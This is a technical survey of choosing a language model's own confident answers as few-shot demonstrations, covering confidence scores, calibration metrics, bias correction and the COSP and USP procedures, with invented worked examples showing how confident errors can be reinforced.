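# Using model confidence to choose self-generated demonstrations: calibration, selection bias and the reinforcement of errors

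## Self-generated demonstrations and the loop that selects them

Large language models usually answer questions more accurately when the prompt contains a few worked examples of the same kind of question. People normally write these examples, but a model can also generate its own. The model answers unlabeled questions, a selection rule picks the answers with the highest confidence, and those questions and answers become examples in later prompts. This method needs no human labels and often raises accuracy, but a wrong answer given with high confidence passes the selection rule as easily as a correct one.

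### Language models, prompts and demonstrations

A language model takes in text, the prompt, and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. To produce text, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. The probabilities come from pre-training. *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) describes this stage as adjusting the model's weights, its internal numbers, so that it gives as much probability as possible to the token that came next in a huge collection of web pages, textbooks, papers and code. A model with only this training is a base model.

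A base model treats a question as text to continue. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows Llama 3.1 405B Base continuing "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gives the name and the dates of the two terms and stops. The best-known early example of such training is OpenAI's InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) argued that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions. Their 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs, and the team trained GPT-3 on both. Human raters then preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT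 to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

The usual way to get a base model to do a task is to put demonstrations in its prompt. A demonstration is an example question with its answer, placed before the question to be answered. The standard terms come from the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020). Zero-shot prompting uses an instruction and no demonstrations, one-shot uses one demonstration, and few-shot uses several, typically 10 to 100 in that paper. The model's weights don't change, so the demonstrations affect its answer only as text in the prompt. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. On some other datasets, mostly inference and reading comprehension, it did poorly even with demonstrations.

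True/false questions make it easy to read a model's answer from its probabilities. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, write out a question, then a proposed answer, then the words "I think this Claim is". The next token should be True or False, and anyone with access to the model's probabilities can compare the two without generating text. The comparison gives both an answer and a number for how strongly the probabilities favour it.

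### The selection loop

The methods in this field differ in many details but share a common procedure.

1. Put each unlabelled question to the model zero-shot and record the answer.
2. Give every answer a confidence score, meaning a number computed from the model's outputs that should rise with the chance that the answer is right. For a true/false question this can be the probability of the chosen word. For a longer problem it can be the share of repeated attempts that end in the same answer.
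3. Use the scores to keep some of the answered questions and drop the rest.
4. Place the kept questions, with the model's answers, in the prompt as demonstrations.
5. Ask the questions again, or ask new ones, with those demonstrations in front.
6. Stop, or go back to step 2 with the new answers.

Bootstrapping uses the predictions of one round as demonstrations in the next. Confident bootstrapping reuses only the most confident predictions. Both names come from *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues. In their confident version, the model labels 512 examples in a round, and the 64 most confident True answers and the 64 most confident False answers become demonstrations in the next, which keeps the two labels balanced.

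This example shows how the loop works in a single run on five claims, with invented probabilities. The rule keeps any answer whose probability is at least 0.90. In the second pass, the prompt for a kept claim does not include that claim as a demonstration.

| Claim | Truth | Probability of "True", first pass | Answer | Kept? | Probability of "True", second pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon is the capital of Portugal | True | 0.97 | True | yes | 0.98 |
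| Spiders are insects | False | 0.06 | False | yes | 0.04 |
| The Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon | False | 0.93 | True | yes | 0.95 |
| The Brooklyn Bridge opened before the Eiffel Tower | True | 0.61 | True | no | 0.74 |
| 91 is a prime number | False | 0.56 | True | no | 0.35 |

In the first pass the model gets three of the five right. Three answers meet the confidence threshold, including the wrong answer about the Great Wall. In the second pass, with demonstrations in the prompt, the model changes its answer on 91 to False, which is correct (91 is 7 times 13), and accuracy rises to four out of five. Gains like this make the method attractive. But every confidence score has also risen, including the score of the Great Wall answer, which is still wrong and would qualify again in a third pass with a higher score than before. Someone watching this run without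 an answer key would see no sign of the error.

The three kept labels also fit more than one task. They could mark whether each claim is true, with one mistake, or whether most people believe it, with no mistakes. Because a model uses demonstrations to infer the task, a wrong label can mislead it about the task as well as add an error.

### Why do without labels

Anyone who can write eight good demonstrations of a familiar task in an afternoon has little need for a model to generate them. Self-generated demonstrations are more useful when the tasks are many or specialised. Wan and Sun (2023), in *Zero-shot adaptive prompting of large language models*, point out that a general-purpose model covers too many tasks for people to write examples for each, and that sample answers are hard to produce for tasks such as summarising long articles or answering medical questions. Labels for training cost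 far more than demonstrations. Lambert puts a smaller contract for preference data (human judgements of which of two responses is better) at about $500,000, delivered over about six weeks. Teams commonly discard a good part of the early batches.

The other reason is that for some tasks, people cannot supply reliable labels at any price. Researchers working on this problem study unsupervised elicitation, which means getting a model to apply what it already knows to a task without external labels. Wen and colleagues tested a case where the model does better than people. The task was to tell which of two blog posts was written by a man and which by a woman. Five human annotators scored 60% on the test questions. A model prompted with labels it had generated itself scored 80%, the same as when it was prompted with ground-truth labels, which are the answers the dataset gives as correct.

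It is less clear how much of that advantage came from the self-generated labels. Shrivastava and colleagues reran the task and got about 75% zero-shot, compared with about 65% in the earlier paper, perhaps because the prompt format differed. On their figures, the model was already well ahead of the annotators without any demonstrations, so there was little left to gain.

The researchers could check their results on the blog task because the bloggers had recorded their own gender. Where people cannot supply labels, as in the intended applications, a team can still run the loop but cannot directly check whether it worked, and has to rely on results from tasks where labels exist. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that those test datasets could make the methods look better than they are.

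### SG-ICL and Self-ICL

Letting a model write its own demonstrations predates the confidence filter. *Self-Generated In-Context Learning* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2022) introduced SG-ICL and tested it with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on four text-classification datasets. Two are for classifying the sentiment of film reviews, and two are for judging whether one sentence follows from another. For each test review, the prompt contains that review and a request for, say, a "negative" review. The model's new review and the label "negative" form one demonstration. Eight of these go before the test review.

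SG-ICL beat zero-shot prompting on all four datasets. On the two sentiment datasets, eight self-generated demonstrations did better than up to five real labelled ones, which is the basis for the paper's estimate that a self-generated demonstration is worth about 0.6 of a real one. Results also varied less from run to run than with real examples picked at random. Part of the benefit came from showing the model the test review while it wrote the demonstrations. Demonstrations written from the label alone were less similar to the test review (a cosine similarity of about 0.07, against about 0.31) and helped less.

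In SG-ICL, the model is given a label and writes text to match it, so it never answers a question when making a demonstration. A demonstration can be wrong only if the text does not fit the label, as when a "negative" review reads as praise. SG-ICL does not filter demonstrations by confidence. It also requires the set of possible labels in advance, which limits it to classification.

*Self-ICL* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) removed that restriction. Given a task description and one test question, the model generates three similar questions, answers each zero-shot, and then answers the test question using the three question-answer pairs as demonstrations. Answers that a model supplies and nobody has checked are called pseudo-labels, and Self-ICL keeps all three.

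The team ran it with an InstructGPT model on 23 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks chosen because earlier models had done badly on them. Average accuracy rose from 50.81% to 53.93% when the model answered directly, and from 53.22% to 55.54% when it wrote out its reasoning first. Three real demonstrations gave 55.49%. With direct answers, accuracy rose by almost 19 points on a navigation task but fell by 22 on a task about sequences of events in time. Real demonstrations also did poorly on the latter task, so wrong pseudo-labels probably don't fully explain the drop. On two other models, the average gain was a little over one point.

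Chen and colleagues also replaced the pseudo-labels with random ones. Accuracy dropped but stayed above the zero-shot level. Part of a demonstration's benefit therefore comes from its format and subject matter, whether or not its answer is right. *Z-ICL* (Lyu, Min and colleagues, 2022) had already built a method on this observation. It took sentences resembling the test input from a text corpus, attached random labels, and matched few-shot prompting with real labelled data on nine classification datasets. Since demonstrations with random labels can outperform zero-shot prompting, any accuracy that the confidence filter seems to add has to be measured against random-label baselines.

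### Three rules for what to reuse

Self-ICL and plain bootstrapping reuse everything the model produces, while confident bootstrapping reuses only the outputs with high confidence scores. COSP, a Google method, is the other well-known example of a confidence rule. It samples several answers to each question and favours questions on which the samples agree. Wan and Sun, who describe COSP, turned to confidence because their trials showed that a bad demonstration could be worse than none. They use it as a "proxy of correctness" because they can compute it without labels.

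If the correct answers are available, a more direct rule is to keep an output only when its final answer matches the known one. Reinforced in-context learning uses this answer-key filter to fill a prompt, and STaR uses it to choose training data. The filter checks only the final answer, however, and Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Observation to Intervention* that a model can reach the right answer by a shortcut and attach reasoning that had no part in producing it. On maths problems with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the answer-key filter kept 86% of the candidates, while a stricter test that also checked whether the same steps solve similar problems kept 52%.

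Keeping all five claims in the table gives five demonstrations, three of them right. The confidence rule gives three, two of them right. Selecting with an answer key also gives three, all of them right, because it replaces the Great Wall with the Brooklyn Bridge, which the model answered correctly but with a probability of only 0.61. The confidence rule cannot make that exchange, because its only input is a number from the same model that produced the answer, and it does not check whether the answer is true.

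How good a substitute that number is depends on what the model's probabilities reflect. Chan and colleagues hold that a base model's objective is likely text, and that correct answers are incidental to it. A good textbook may print a wrong answer to explain the mistake, and a base model trained on such books may also continue a question with a wrong answer. Wen and colleagues hold instead that pre-training has already given models a rich representation of concepts such as truthfulness and mathematical correctness, and that the remaining task is to elicit it. The two positions are partly compatible, since a model could have learned which claims are true and still, in a given prompt, put its probability on what people tend to say. Demonstrations are supposed to correct this, and this method uses the model's own confidence to choose them. The value of the filter therefore depends on how often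 the model's most confident answers are wrong, and on how those wrong answers affect later ones once they are in the prompt. How often they are wrong is partly a question of calibration, the agreement between stated probability and actual frequency.

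## What a confidence score measures and when it can rank answers

Whether the confidence filter works depends only partly on calibration. A rule that keeps the 64 highest-scoring answers uses only their order, which can be good even when the scores are far too high. Other rules depend on the scores' actual values. The choice of score also matters, because different scores have different weaknesses.

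### Five scores for one claim

In the earlier five-claim example, the model gave "True" a probability of 0.61 for the claim that the Brooklyn Bridge opened before the Eiffel Tower. If "True" and "False" share all the probability, "False" gets 0.39. The numbers for this claim are all invented, and all logarithms are natural.

One common score is the gap between the log-probabilities of the two labels:

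|log p(True) − log p(False)| = |log 0.61 − log 0.39| = 0.45

A gap of zero means the labels are equally likely. For the Great Wall claim, where "True" had 0.93, the gap is 2.59.

Another is the entropy of the label probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread:

−Σ p(y) log p(y) = −(0.61 × log 0.61 + 0.39 × log 0.39) = 0.67

Entropy is at most 0.69 for two labels, and low entropy means high confidence. The Great Wall claim has an entropy of 0.25. With two labels, entropy and the gap between the top two probabilities always rank questions the same way, but with three labels they can disagree. For example, label probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 have lower entropy than 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26, but a much smaller gap.

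Both scores need the model's token probabilities, which companies selling access to their models often restrict (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *ConfidenceBench*). Even with access, someone has to decide which tokens count as the answer ("True", "true", "Yes"), and such choices change the measured confidence (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*).

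When the answer is a sentence or a chain of reasoning, the usual choice is the average token log-probability. Suppose the model answers the bridge question in four tokens, with probabilities 0.90, 0.50, 0.80 and 0.95:

(1/L) × Σ log p(token | earlier text) = (log 0.90 + log 0.50 + log 0.80 + log 0.95) / 4 = −0.27

Taking the exponential of this average gives a typical probability per token, here 0.76. Averaging corrects for length, because multiplying the probabilities penalises long answers, but it also lets predictable tokens raise the score. Adding four tokens at 0.99 each raises it to 0.87 without changing the claim about the bridge. A model may also put nearly all its probability on Paris as the capital of France but divide it among "Paris", "It's Paris" and longer sentences, so that each one scores low. Gu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Many-Shot In-Context Learning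 with Self-Generated Annotations*, call the negative of the average log probability "entropy", though it is not the label entropy above.

Agreement among repeated samples, or self-consistency, avoids the phrasing problem by comparing only final answers. If the model answers the bridge question ten times and seven answers end in "True", the score is

(samples giving the most common answer) / (all samples) = 7/10 = 0.7

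Measuring confidence by the agreement among several sampled answers doesn't require access to probabilities, but it multiplies the computation and requires a way to tell when two answers are the same. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) observe in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that mathematics has clear answer formats, while many general tasks have no suitable rule for counting votes.

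With fewer possible labels, high agreement is more likely to occur by chance. If a model picked "True" or "False" by coin flip, ten samples would reach an agreement of 0.7 or more 34% of the time. With ten equally likely options, that would happen about once in 11,000 questions. Agreement also depends on the sampling temperature, which divides the log-probabilities before the program picks a token. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 would raise the expected share of "True" on the bridge claim from 0.61 to 0.71. If the model answers in a single token, sampling at temperature 1 only gives a noisy estimate of a probability that someone with access to the model's token probabilities could read directly. Repeated samples add more when the model reasons first, since different lines of reasoning can then end in the same answer.

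The last option is to ask the model how confident it is. If it writes "80%", the score is 0.8. This takes one query and works with any model. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense object that stated confidence depends on how the prompt is phrased, and that it conflates whether the model has information about its own uncertainty with whether its words express that information accurately. Stated numbers are also coarse. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which models estimated a person's lifespan, and six chat models gave round numbers 91% of the time. If 200 answers all have a stated confidence of 90%, a rule that selects the best 64 has to break the tie some other way.

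### Right numbers and right order

A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence 0.8, 80% are right, and likewise at every other level. The standard measure of departure from this is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers in each:

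ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total number of answers. The Brier score, which uses no bins, is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better on both measures.

Discrimination is how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. Its usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A more direct measure for selection is the accuracy of the top fraction, which is the share of right answers among those the rule would keep.

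A model's confidence scores can rank its answers perfectly and still be poorly calibrated, while well-calibrated scores may not rank answers at all. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. Model A gives every right answer a confidence of 0.99 and every wrong answer 0.95, so its scores separate right from wrong but average far above its 70% accuracy. Model B gives every answer 0.70, which matches its accuracy but provides no way to rank the answers.

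| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.978 | 0.70 |
| ECE with ten equal bins | 0.278 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.271 | 0.210 |
| AUROC | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy of the top half | 100% | 70% on average |

Model A is badly calibrated because it assigns near-certain confidence to 30 wrong answers, yet keeping the top half of its answers by confidence yields 50 correct demonstrations. Model B is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for selection because it gives every answer the same one. Model B also has the better Brier score. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense use a model like B to separate calibration from accuracy. They consider AUROC the less useful measure for deployment, where a user needs to know how far to trust a single answer. For choosing demonstrations, AUROC is the more useful measure.

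The two properties are related, though. If a calibrated score varies from answer to answer, the answers with higher scores are right more often. Model B's scores can't rank its answers because they don't vary.

AUROC also has a weakness here, because it averages over all pairs of answers while the filter keeps only the most confident ones. A few very confident errors can ruin a small set of demonstrations but barely affect AUROC. Suppose a third model also gets 70 of 100 right, with five wrong answers at the very top of its ranking and the other 25 at the bottom. Its AUROC is a respectable 0.83, but only five of its ten most confident answers are right, whereas ten picked at random would include seven right answers on average.

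In a recent test on research mathematics, a model's confidence scores were usable for ranking problems but very poorly calibrated. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis for which it put its chance of success at 50% or more. An audit reduced the list to 87. The model's average stated probability for these was 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved nine, all with computer-checked proofs. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.513, and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that results from forecasting 0.5 for every problem.

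The AUROC was nonetheless 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems with a probability of 0.75 or more (23.5%), compared with 7.1% of the rest, but it still failed the other 13, including the only problem in the top band, at 0.90. These ranking figures are rough because there were only nine successes, several of them on closely related problems. The forecasts were also made before an attempt, whereas a selection loop scores answers that already exist.

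### When the size of the number matters

Some selection rules, such as a fixed threshold, depend on the confidence scores themselves as well as their order. A rule that keeps every answer above 0.90 would keep all 100 of model A's answers, including the 30 wrong ones, and none of model B's. Model A's perfect ranking helps only if the threshold is set between 0.95 and 0.99, and finding that range requires labels. AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, have the same problem. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents stated 77% confidence on average halfway through a task and succeeded 31% of the time. Correcting the scores would not change the AUROC, but it could change which cases pass a fixed threshold.

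Comparing answers across tasks also requires a given confidence score to correspond to the same accuracy in each task, and Michael and colleagues found that it often doesn't. Across their question sets, 11 models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. The models tended to be overconfident on logic problems from the American law school admission test, where accuracy averaged 58.6%, but were mostly underconfident on science trivia and on reading questions from the SAT, a college admission test. People show the same pattern, and one explanation is that confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. A single cut-off over a mixed pool would therefore accept too many logic answers and too few science answers, given how often each kind is right.

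Labels within one task can differ in the same way. If a model's "True" answers come with inflated probabilities, the top of a single ranked list will consist mostly of "True" answers. Confident bootstrapping avoids this by using an equal quota for each label, so scores only have to rank answers well within each label. However, it fills both quotas even if one label's answers are much less reliable.

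Calibration matters most when deciding whether to reuse any answers at all. Ranking alone can't settle this, because there is always a top fraction to keep. Gu and colleagues usually set their cutoff at the 90th percentile, which would keep a tenth of the answers even on a task where the model was guessing. With calibrated scores, the average confidence of the kept answers estimates their accuracy, so a team without labels could see that only 55% of its best demonstrations were likely to be right and decide not to reuse them.

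### Rescaling and bias correction

Temperature scaling is a standard way to correct overconfidence. Like sampling temperature, it divides all log-probabilities by a number T, but here T is chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on labelled examples. With two labels, this divides the gap between their log-probabilities by T. T is the same for every question, so the ranking of questions by confidence doesn't change, and neither does the answer to each question.

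In the five-claim example, setting T = 2 lowers the confidence of the Lisbon answer from 0.97 to 0.85, of the spider answer from 0.94 to 0.80, and of the wrong Great Wall answer from 0.93 to 0.78. A rule that keeps the top three would still choose the same claims, but the rule with a threshold of 0.90 would now keep none.

Temperature scaling is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of answers by top probability only when there are two labels and one shared temperature T. If one question has label probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 and another has 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26, the first ranks higher. At T = 0.5, their top probabilities become 0.51 and 0.63, so the second ranks higher. Fitting a separate T for each prompt or task can also change how answers from different prompts or tasks rank against each other.

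Another correction, also called calibration, aims to remove a model's bias toward certain labels. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (Tan, Hou and colleagues, 2025) traces it to *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao and colleagues, 2021), which examines why few-shot prompts favour some labels. A model may lean toward the most frequent label among the demonstrations, the label of the last demonstrations, or words that were common in its training text. The method estimates this bias by giving the model an input with no content, then divides each label's probability by the probability it received there and rescales. For two labels, this subtracts a constant from log p(True) − log p(False). If the model leans toward "True", answers of "True" lose confidence and answers of "False" gain it, so both the ranking and the answers can change.

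Suppose that an empty claim gets "True" with probability 0.85. The constant is then log(0.85/0.15) = 1.73, and the five claims change as follows.

| Claim | Log-probability of "True" minus "False", before | After | Answer after | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon is the capital of Portugal | 3.48 | 1.74 | True | yes |
| Spiders are insects | −2.75 | −4.49 | False | yes |
| The Great Wall is visible from the Moon | 2.59 | 0.85 | True | no |
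| The Brooklyn Bridge opened first | 0.45 | −1.29 | False | no |
| 91 is a prime number | 0.24 | −1.49 | False | yes |

The three most confident answers are now those on spiders, Lisbon and 91, all correct, and the Great Wall answer has dropped to last. The correction has also turned a right answer about the Brooklyn Bridge into a wrong one, so accuracy is still three out of five. The better ranking also depends heavily on the estimate, since at 0.80 instead of 0.85 the Great Wall claim would have stayed in third place. *Prototypical Calibration for Few-shot Learning of Language Models* (2022) criticises contentless inputs because they do not capture a model's bias precisely and so lead to over- or under-correction.

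Correcting a model's bias toward one label does not necessarily make its probabilities match how often its answers are correct. Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, tested a related bias correction on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini over eight classification tasks with randomly chosen demonstrations, and average expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 25.7% to 27.8%. Temperature scaling cut it to 9.1%.

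### What pre-training and post-training do to confidence

The older view, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense summarise it, is that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that further training makes them less so. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath and colleagues (2022), is a standard reference for the idea that models carry usable information about their own errors. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 documented a loss of calibration after training on human feedback. Few developers have since published such measurements. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the public reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The evidence on current models comes mostly from outside researchers.

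*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough study of base models, measures confidence by agreement among samples. The researchers drew 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the largest group's share as the confidence. They ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of maths problems and two of factual questions. Base models that answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence, were nearly always well calibrated, and small ones were about as well calibrated as large ones.

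Their explanation starts from the training objective. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on one answer to each question in a group and is right on 60% of them. Shifting some probability away from those answers would improve its predictions of the training text. Pre-training should already have found such an easy improvement, provided the model can estimate, before it writes the first word, how its probability is spread over the possible answers. The team proved that a model is calibrated exactly when no improvements of this kind remain. They assumed that pre-training finds these improvements, and the experiments fit that assumption.

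The condition about the first word matters for self-generated demonstrations that include reasoning, because a model usually cannot predict its final answer to a hard maths problem before working through the steps. The argument therefore does not apply to such problems. Base models that reasoned step by step were miscalibrated on maths, but they were underconfident. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, even when it had only a weak plurality. A strict agreement threshold would discard many of those correct answers.

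Reinforcement learning usually pushes confidence up. Reasoning models are commonly rewarded only when the final answer is correct, and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that this reward carries no information about how confident the model should be. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) show in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that the expected reward, without a term that favours variety, is highest when the model puts all its probability on a single correct response. The model's probability can be just as concentrated when it gets similar questions wrong. When they trained Qwen3-8B this way, its mean confidence on competition maths problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. A part of ECE that counts only overconfident bins grew from 0.312 to 0.362. Squeezing scores into a narrow band need not change their order,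 but it makes thresholds hard to set and makes it easier for noise to rank a wrong answer above a right one.

Calibration also depends on the kind of post-training. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the base Mistral-7B model and a version trained to imitate example answers were better calibrated than a version trained further on preferences between answers. Imitation, unlike preference training, uses the same kind of objective as pre-training. Developers can also reward calibration directly. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes one such method, and Ma and colleagues' method cut Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.435 to 0.128 with about the same accuracy as ordinary reinforcement learning. Both methods need known answers during training.

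Wording also affects tuned models more. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that rephrasing questions changed the answers of Llama 2's chat version more than those of its base version. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite a finding that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. If that carries over to demonstrations, presenting self-generated answers as the model's earlier turns could raise its confidence in them whether or not they are true.

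### Stated confidence and confident errors

Results on stated confidence vary widely between models. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions and scored their stated probabilities. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both with a Brier score of 0.103 (lower is better), close to a human volunteer's 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% each time. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 and stated a confidence either near 25% or between 80% and 100% for nearly all its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, and its Brier score matched Claude's to three decimal places, so it only weakly supports the paper's emphasis on the most accurate model not being the best calibrated. The five models that did worse than the guessing baseline are better evidence that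 accuracy and calibration can differ.

Findings conflict on whether stated confidence can rank one model's answers. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents' stated confidence was consistently too high but still useful as a ranking, much as with the maths conjectures. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study on attributing texts to authors by age, the stated confidence of five of six frontier models was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher for wrong answers. Average confidence differed widely and reliably between the models, so pooling their answers could make confidence look informative when it mainly identifies the model. That would not help a loop that runs on a single model. The task is too narrow to support conclusions about arithmetic or trivia, but it does show that confidence that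 ranks a model's answers well on one task may not do so on another.

Agreement between samples can also give a wrong answer a high score. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that the model gives at its most likely setting and then repeats, in the same or different words, in all 15 further samples. Such an answer gets the highest possible agreement score, and drawing more samples is unlikely to expose it. Reasoning doesn't reliably prevent overconfidence either. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) traces part of the overconfidence of reasoning models to particular sequences of words in their reasoning, and suppressing them improved calibration.

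### How demonstrations change the scores

After the first round of the loop, every confidence score comes from a prompt that already contains demonstrations. The available measurements use correctly labelled demonstrations, so they probably show the favourable case.

*A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2023) found that the first few demonstrations often raised both accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) in LLaMA models. When LLaMA-30B classified the sentiment of film reviews, one demonstration raised accuracy from 61% to 93% and ECE from 0.083 to 0.163. With eight demonstrations, accuracy was 96% and ECE had fallen back to 0.080. On a commonsense question set, where the model reasoned before answering, ECE stayed above its starting level, rising from 0.048 with no demonstrations to 0.289 with eight.

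The variety of the demonstrations also mattered. With eight different examples, the smaller LLaMA-7B reached 95% accuracy on film reviews with an ECE of 0.064. Repeating a single example, in two different ways, lowered accuracy to 82% and 61% and raised ECE to 0.111 and 0.219. A confidence filter that picks many near-identical questions could have a similar but milder effect.

Dhar and colleagues also found that accuracy and calibration don't always improve together in newer models. More demonstrations usually raised accuracy but improved average ECE only slightly. On one task about when to call a software tool, ECE got worse while accuracy held steady. With randomly chosen demonstrations, average ECE was 10.2% for Qwen3.5-9B, 20.9% for the small Gemma 4 model they tested, and 12.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash on a smaller set of tasks. Choosing demonstrations similar to the question lowered all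 three figures, but none fell below 8%.

Average calibration can also improve while the model becomes more confident in some of its wrong answers. *Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models* (2024) found that extra demonstrations reduced ECE but not a second measure of calibration error. The paper suggests that demonstrations steady the model on questions it can answer, improving ECE, but may only make it more confident on questions it cannot answer. The wrong Great Wall answer in the invented example followed that pattern. As confidence in wrong answers rises, the same threshold can let through more of them in the second round than in the first.

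Dhar and colleagues' remedy is a small separate model that uses the language model's confidence and correctness on each demonstration to adjust its confidence on the new question. This reduced average ECE to between 4% and 7% on all four language models they tested. But the method relies on correct labels in the prompt to determine whether the language model was right. With self-generated demonstrations, the only labels are the language model's earlier answers, so a mistake it makes twice would count as a success and as a reason to trust its confidence.

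## Two selection procedures in detail: COSP and USP

COSP and USP are two procedures for choosing self-generated demonstrations without labels. *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Self-Adaptive Prompting* (Wan, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduced COSP (consistency-based self-adaptive prompting) for reasoning problems with a single right answer. *Universal Self-Adaptive Prompting* (USP; Wan, Sun and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to classification, short answers and long texts.

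Both procedures run the selection loop once and rely on confident answers being right more often. Wan and Sun acknowledge that this depends on how good the model's uncertainty estimates are. The tests used GPT-3 and Google's PaLM and PaLM 2, which are now several generations old.

### COSP step by step

The test questions themselves, without their answers, serve as the unlabelled pool.

1. Put each question to the model seven times, followed by "Let's think step by step". Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 (0.4 for GPT-3) makes the attempts differ.
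2. Find the most common final answer to each question and keep only the attempts that reach it. Also discard obviously bad attempts, such as arithmetic answers without numbers, very short texts, and attempts in which the model starts asking itself new questions.
3. Score each remaining attempt by the disagreement among the seven answers and the repetition within the attempt. Lower scores are better.
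4. Take the attempt with the lowest score as the first demonstration. Pick four more one at a time, adding a penalty for similarity to those already chosen and never using the same question twice.
5. Put the demonstrations in front of each question and ask it seven more times.
6. Take the most common answer among all 14 attempts as the final answer.

The measure of disagreement is normalised entropy:

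H = −Σ p(a) log p(a) / log 7

Here p(a) is the share of the seven attempts that end in answer a. H is 0 when all seven agree and 1 when all seven differ, and COSP is meant to select questions with low values. Taken literally, the printed formulas would make both procedures select the questions with the most disagreement, because COSP's formula lacks the minus sign although COSP picks the lowest score, while USP's formula for short answers has the minus sign although USP picks the highest. The explanations in both papers make clear that low entropy is preferred.

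| How the seven answers split | Share of the most common answer | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 100% | 0 |
| 6, 1 | 86% | 0.21 |
| 4, 3 | 57% | 0.35 |
| 5, 1, 1 | 71% | 0.41 |
| all different | 14% | 1 |

As the table shows, the answer with the most support does not always have the lowest entropy. A question whose seven attempts split four to three scores better than one where five attempts agree and the other two each give a different answer. This hardly matters on an easy dataset, because many questions tie at zero entropy and are ranked by the other terms in the score.

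To measure repetition, COSP cuts an attempt into phrases at the punctuation marks, and a small language model turns each phrase into a vector. The repetition score is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of phrases. The full score is then

score = H + 0.2 × repetition

with both terms rescaled to a common range. From the second demonstration on, COSP adds 0.2 times the similarity to the closest demonstration already chosen. The team fixed the weight of 0.2 in advance and did not tune it.

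The final vote counts answers from both rounds, which limits how much the demonstrations can correct. If all seven first-round attempts gave the same wrong answer, the right answer can at most tie with it, even if the demonstrations lead the model to the right answer in all seven second-round attempts.

### Auto-CoT, which looks only at the questions

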